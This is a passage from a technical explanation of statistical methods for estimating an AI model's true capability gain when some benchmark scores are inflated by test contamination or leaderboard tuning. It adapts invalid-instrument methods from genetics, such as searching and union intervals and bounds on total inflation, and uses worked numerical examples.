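The cost of the training is unlikely to deter a large company, because twelve benchmarks of 500 questions each make only 6,000 training examples. The risk of detection is a stronger deterrent. If an audit has a 20% chance of detecting each manipulated benchmark, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of detecting at least one of five and a 93% chance of detecting at least one of twelve. But if each clean benchmark has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an audit of 24 clean benchmarks would still produce at least one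 alarm 71% of the time. One alarm would therefore prove little, and an auditor would need several, or stronger evidence such as a model reciting test questions.

The reply is much weaker when developers avoid training on test items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines how a developer can overfit a test through leaderboard feedback alone, ranking first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, which found that companies had tested dozens of private model variants and published the best. Such selection puts no test questions in the training data, so a search of that data would not reveal it. New questions can reveal the part of the gain that depends on particular test items, and *NitiBench+* keeps 672 of its 1,670 questions in reserve to replace its test set if it leaks.

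## Estimates that need less than a clean majority

A developer who can't assume most benchmarks are clean can still estimate the true effect, though usually as a range instead of a single number. Even when most benchmarks are clean, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow.

### Intervals that trust the selection

Hard thresholding and the confidence interval method both select the benchmarks that look clean, then calculate an interval as if that choice were certainly right. The choice is wrong when it includes slightly inflated benchmarks, which can look clean.

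Suppose a training change adds 4 points on each of seven benchmarks of 5,000 questions and inflates two of the scores by a further 3. Apart from noise, the gains are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7. On tests of this length, two gains count as agreeing unless they differ by more than about 3.7 points, so hard thresholding keeps all seven. It estimates a gain of 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 5.6, which excludes the true gain of 4.

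A developer who always pooled these seven benchmarks would get an interval containing the true gain only 36% of the time. With 500 questions per test, this would be 89%, because the interval would be wide enough to make up for the bias. Longer tests therefore make the interval less reliable, until they are long enough for the developer to detect the two inflated scores.

Guo calls instruments like these two benchmarks "locally invalid", meaning they are invalid by too little to detect with the available data. One of his simulations had ten instruments, of which four were valid, two had ratios only 0.1 above the true effect of 1, and four had ratios far from it. When the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, the intervals from both selection methods contained the true effect less often.

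### Searching instead of selecting

Guo's searching interval does not require deciding which instruments are valid. For benchmarks with known loadings, it extends the earlier test of the majority rule, in which a benchmark is consistent with a candidate value of τ if its observed change is close enough to λ_j τ. For seven benchmarks and a 95% interval, close enough means within 2.69 standard errors. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest candidate that is consistent with more than half of the benchmarks.

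The margin is wide enough that, with a probability of at least 95%, the true effect is consistent with all the clean benchmarks at once. When it is, and the clean benchmarks are a majority, the search keeps the true effect regardless of the scores on the other benchmarks.

In the example, the five clean benchmarks accept every gain from 1.4 to 6.6 points, and the two inflated ones accept gains from 4.4 to 9.6. At least four benchmarks accept a candidate only if it lies between 1.4 and 6.6, so the interval is 1.4 to 6.6, which contains the true gain of 4. A developer who knew which five benchmarks were clean could calculate a much narrower interval, 3.1 to 4.9. The search tests candidates against each benchmark separately, so it does not gain the precision that comes from averaging.

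Guo recovers some of that precision by sampling. The procedure adds random noise to the estimates, 1,000 times by default, and repeats the search each time with a much smaller margin. Some draws will land close to the true values, and a small margin is enough for those. The final interval runs from the lowest value that any search kept to the highest. In Guo's simulation, these intervals contained the true effect as often as intended. They were about as long as intervals from an oracle method that was given the size of the bias from selection errors.

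### The union interval

Searching still needs a clean majority, or a clean plurality in the version Guo built for the plurality rule. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that at least v instruments are valid. The researcher chooses v, which can be as low as one.

The developer lists every set of v benchmarks, calculates a 95% interval from each set as if all its members were clean, and takes the union of those intervals. At least one set contains only clean benchmarks, and the developer doesn't need to know which. That set's interval contains the true effect 95% of the time, so the union contains it at least that often.

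Most of the other sets include inflated benchmarks and lengthen the union for no benefit. Kang and colleagues therefore first test whether the benchmarks in each set agree, and drop the sets that fail. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, they allow 1% for this test and 4% for the intervals.

The method can help in the case that defeated both the median and the largest agreeing group. Practice problems for one suite had inflated four benchmarks equally, giving implied effects of 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 where the true effect was 2. If all the loadings are 1 and each implied effect has a standard error of 0.5, the union intervals are:

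| Benchmarks assumed clean (at least) | Union interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | empty |
| 4 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 2.6, and 4.4 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 2.7, and 4.3 to 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 to 3.0, and 4.0 to 6.0 |

A developer who assumes that four benchmarks are clean gets a confident but wrong answer. Assuming three instead gives an interval in two pieces, one of which contains the true effect. The developer can't tell from the scores which piece is right, but knows there are two candidates.

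The table also works as a sensitivity analysis, which Kang and colleagues recommend. Zero is outside every interval, so the training change improved the model if at least one of the seven benchmarks is clean. The method gives no guarantee if none of them is clean.

Noise weakens the test of agreement. If the standard errors were 1 instead of 0.5, sets that mix 2s and 5s would pass, and the union for three clean benchmarks would be a single interval from 0.8 to 6.2.

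The main obstacle in genetics is computing time. The 96 variants for body mass index mentioned earlier have about 6 × 10²⁷ subsets of 49, the smallest majority. Seven benchmarks have only 35 subsets of four, which a laptop can check in well under a second.

### Intervals for body mass index and blood pressure

The UK Biobank comparison in the review by Kang and colleagues gives a sense of how much these weaker assumptions reduce precision on real data. It uses ten genetic variants, so a majority means at least six. The table lists 95% intervals for the effect of one unit of body mass index on systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury.

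| Method | Variants assumed valid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Union interval | at least 6 of 10 | −0.80 to 1.27 |
| G-estimator | at least 6 of 10 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
| G-estimator | at least 8 of 10 | 0.17 to 0.65 |

The G-estimator creates new instruments from combinations of genetic variants carried by the same person. A single pair of training runs has no equivalent to these combinations, so a developer can't use the estimator.

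Even with nearly 300,000 participants, the union interval for a bare majority of valid variants includes zero, so it does not show whether extra weight raises or lowers blood pressure. Assuming eight valid variants made the G-estimator's interval exclude zero, but not the union interval.

The two clusters of estimates do not correspond to different assumptions. The median gave about 0.40, while sisVIVE and the adaptive Lasso gave about 0.68, although all three rely on some form of majority. Guo's search with sampling also fell in the upper cluster. The lower cluster was close to the estimate from ordinary two-stage least squares with all ten variants, and the upper cluster was close to the estimate from a plain regression without instruments. Neither resemblance shows which cluster is right. A developer who finds a similar split between methods should report both values, since reporting only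 one would hide the disagreement.

### Luck in a single training run

The intervals so far account only for noise from the limited number of test questions. Training is also random, for example in the order of the data, and this randomness affects every benchmark scored on the same run.

If luck makes the new model better than its comparison model by u capability units, the observed changes become

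d_j = λ_j (τ + u) + b_j

This has the same form as inflation from a shared answer format. The median, the largest agreeing group and the union interval therefore all estimate τ + u rather than τ, and longer tests do not correct the error.

Repeating the training reduces the error from luck. If, for example, luck shifts a model's scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run with the change and one without it has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from luck alone, about half of a true gain of 4. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.95. The developer can take the median implied effect for each pair of runs, average the five medians, and base an interval on how much they vary. The developer must allow for question noise separately, because all the runs are tested on the same questions.

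Pairing training runs can remove some of the luck from a comparison. For each of five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, Shihab and colleagues trained one copy of a model with leaked questions and one without. Both copies started from the same model and trained on the same background text for the same number of steps. Leaked answers without questions at first appeared to have an effect, but it came from drift that also occurred in the clean copies. A developer testing a new data mix can't match the runs so closely, because the data differ, but can still use the same starting model and settings for both.

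Repeated runs matter less to someone choosing between two finished models. If one of them was lucky in training, its users keep the benefit.

### When inflation can only raise scores

Contamination and direct optimisation usually push scores up. If inflation is never negative and all the loadings are positive, then

r_j = τ + b_j/λ_j ≥ τ

Every implied effect is then at least as large as the true effect, and the smallest one is the tightest upper limit. With perfect data, the smallest implied effect equals τ as long as at least one of the seven benchmarks is clean, even if the other six are inflated in any pattern.

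The smallest of the implied effects 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 is 2, which is correct. In the example where a shared answer format had raised every implied effect by 1, giving 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 and 11, the smallest was 3. This overestimates the true effect of 2 but is still correct as an upper limit.

Noise biases the minimum downward. The lowest of seven equally precise clean estimates is on average 1.35 standard errors below the truth. On tests of 500 questions, where a gain has a standard error of about 3.1 points, the minimum of seven would on average show a true gain of 4 points as a loss of 0.2. Adding benchmarks makes this worse, because the lowest of twenty clean estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors too low.

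A developer can allow for the noise by using confidence limits instead of the raw minimum. With seven benchmarks, the steps are:

1. Add 2.69 standard errors to each implied effect and take the lowest result as the upper limit for τ.
2. Subtract 1.96 standard errors from each implied effect and take the lowest result as the lower limit.

The upper limit assumes only that inflation is never negative. The lower limit also needs one clean benchmark. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so together they form a 95% interval. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval for the seven implied effects above is 1.0 to 3.3. The sign restriction rules out the values from 4.0 to 6.0, which were included in the union interval for one clean benchmark.

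A single negative value makes the minimum a poor estimate. Suppose that after a programming stage, six benchmarks each have an implied effect of 4, but the model gets worse at translation, so the seventh has an implied effect of −3. The minimum is −3, although the model improved on everything else. The median would still be 4.

Inflation can also be negative when no skill has suffered. For example, the new model might start writing its answers in a form that an automatic grader can't read. Removing leaked test items from the training data should also lower the scores that depended on them, so the restriction is a poor choice for testing a cleaner data mix. Errors in the loadings can also affect the estimate. If contaminated reference models have made a benchmark's loading too large, its implied effect is too small, and the minimum will tend to select that benchmark.

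Using the second-lowest implied effect protects against one benchmark whose implied effect is too low. But when none is too low, the developer needs two clean benchmarks instead of one.

### A limit on the total inflation

The methods above assume that some benchmarks are perfectly clean. *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments* (Watson, Penn and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a limit on how invalid the instruments are. All of them may directly affect the outcome, as long as these effects are small enough in total or each is within its own limit.

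For benchmarks, one measure of total inflation is the square root of the sum of the squared b_j. Let B be the largest value that the developer considers possible. Since b_j = d_j − λ_j τ, the limit allows only those values of τ for which

Σ (d_j − λ_j τ)² ≤ B²

The left side is smallest at the ordinary least-squares estimate. If B_min is the total inflation at that point, the permitted values are

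least-squares estimate ± √((B² − B_min²) / Σ λ_j²)

Suppose the true effect is 2 and the implied effects are 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 and 10, with loadings of 1 and no noise. The least-squares estimate is the average implied effect, 4, and B_min is 8.5. The last two benchmarks are inflated by 6 and 8, so the true total is √(36 + 64), or 10.

| Limit B | Bounds on the true effect |
|---|---|
| 8 | none: no value of τ fits |
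| 9 | 2.9 to 5.1 (wrong) |
| 10 | 2 to 6 |
| 12 | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| 14 | −0.2 to 8.2 |

The bounds are correct whenever the limit B is at least the true total, even if every benchmark is inflated by the same amount. The majority and plurality rules can give the wrong answer under such shared contamination. But the scores rule out only limits below 8.5. They don't rule out a limit of 9, which produces the narrowest bounds in the table and the wrong answer.

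Watson and colleagues tested their bounds in 684 simulated settings, and the bounds contained the true effect in 683. However, they set the limit 10% above the true amount of leakage, which a real user would not know. The bounds determined the direction of the effect in over half of the trials.

They also suggest asking how large the limit B must be before the bounds include zero. In the example it must be 13.6, which is the total inflation if the training change did nothing for capability and every gain came entirely from elsewhere. A developer who finds that much inflation implausible can conclude that the model improved, without settling on a value of B.

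Limits on inflation are easier to base on evidence when they are set separately for each benchmark. Suppose the gains are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 11 and 18 points, and inflation is never negative. If a developer can argue that leaks added at most 2 points to each of the first five scores and at most 20 to each of the other two, the true gain is between 2 and 4 points, ignoring noise. A leak of 11% of the questions could directly add up to 4.4 points to a score of 60%. If that is the limit for the first five, the range widens to −0.4 to 4, so an audit that can miss leaks of that size can't rule out a true gain of zero. Leaked questions may also help the model answer questions that did not leak, so a limit based on counting leaked questions could be too low.

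### Comparing the average with a robust estimate

A reader who sees only a reported average may simply want to know whether it depends on a few unusual benchmarks. Halpin and Gilbert designed a test for this in education trials. It checks whether the plain average of the effects on individual test questions differs from Halpin's robust estimate, which discounts outliers, by more than sampling error would explain.

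The test is designed to detect item-specific effects that add up to a bias, not those that cancel out. If a school programme raises scores on one question by 3 more than its effect on the skill and on another by 3 less, the average is still right.

The two estimates differed significantly at the 5% level in eight of the 34 datasets, three of which came from a single study. The gap tended to be larger when the reported effect was larger. The robust estimate excluded at least one question in 23 datasets and none in the other 11.

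The gains on long tests were 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 11 and 18 points. Their average is 7, but the robust estimate is 4, because the headline figure of 7 depends on the two benchmarks that gained 11 and 18 points.

The direction of the difference between the average and the robust estimate is less informative. In the earlier example, the true effect is 2 and the implied effects, measured precisely, are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The average of 3.7 is too high, but it is below the robust estimate of 5, which wrongly suggests that it is too low. Halpin and Gilbert warn against interpreting the direction unless fewer than half of the items have effects of their own. They argue that when half or more do, the test can still detect a problem if the biases run in the same direction. It can't detect inflation that raises every implied effect equally, because both estimates then rise by the same amount.

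### Making cleanness known

All these methods use only the scores the developer already has and a set of assumptions. The developer can replace some of the assumptions by designing a test or a training run so that the source of a gain is known.

| Design | What it identifies | Main cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written benchmark | The true effect, if nothing else inflates the new test | Writing enough good questions | Anyone who can query both models |
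| Retraining without the suspect data | What the suspect data added to each score | At least one more training run | The developer, or outsiders if the data and training code are open |
| Randomised exposure | How much seeing test items raises the score on them | Spoiling part of a benchmark, and planning before training | The developer, or researchers training their own models |

A benchmark written after training ended can't have leaked into that training, so it can serve as an anchor. The developer can divide its gain by its loading to get τ, without needing a majority of the benchmarks to be clean. Subtracting λ_j τ from the gain on any other benchmark j then gives the inflation on that benchmark.

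A new test has no past scores from which to estimate its loading, so the developer must first run it on a range of reference models. The test also needs many questions to measure the gain precisely. If both models score about 60% and their answers are independent, a 95% margin of error of 2 points on the gain requires about 4,600 questions. Comparing the two models question by question would usually reduce that number.

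A small anchor can still be useful alongside the public benchmarks. In the union interval for three clean benchmarks, the true effect was either near 2 or near 5, so an anchor only has to be precise enough to distinguish those two values. If it gives roughly 2, the three public benchmarks that imply 2 can be used for a more precise estimate.

As with test items, a bad anchor gives a wrong estimate, so Wallin and Huang suggest comparing the results from several plausible anchors. Two anchors by different writers, with different answer formats and graders, are safer than one test of twice the length. Once a private anchor's questions have passed through another company's servers, an outsider can't be sure that they will stay out of that company's next training run.

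Retraining without the practice problems measures how much they added to each score. Suppose a developer replaces the practice problems in the reinforcement learning stage with the same amount of ordinary material and trains again. If the gains change from 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 11 and 18 to 4 on every benchmark, the practice problems added 7 and 14 points to two scores and nothing to the rest, which strongly suggests that those two scores were inflated. If all seven gains fell instead, the practice problems might have taught a general skill or only a common answer format, and retraining alone could not distinguish between the two.

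The second run also measures a slightly different training change, because it leaves out the suspect material. If that material taught the model real skills, the new estimate understates the original change's effect. Removal is also seldom complete, as published filters missed most of the reworded duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Results vary by chance between runs, so one retrained model may not be enough to detect a small difference.

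In a randomised exposure experiment, the developer randomly splits a benchmark's questions into two halves before training and includes only one half in the training data. The halves are equally hard on average, so a gap between their scores that doesn't appear in a matched clean run measures how much training on the questions raised the score. LeakScale used a version of this design.

The unseen half may not give a clean estimate of τ. In the MuSR experiments, training on duplicates of half the items also raised scores on the other half. Randomising within a benchmark therefore measures only the extra benefit on the exact questions the model saw, and misses any benefit that training on them has for similar questions.

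A developer could instead randomise whole benchmarks, for instance by showing the training team four of seven private tests, chosen at random, and hiding the other three. The team could not deliberately tune for the hidden tests, though these may share a format or grader with the visible ones. There are 35 ways to choose the four, so if tuning had no effect and no two implied effects were equal, the visible tests would have a 1 in 35 (2.9%) chance of showing the four highest implied effects.
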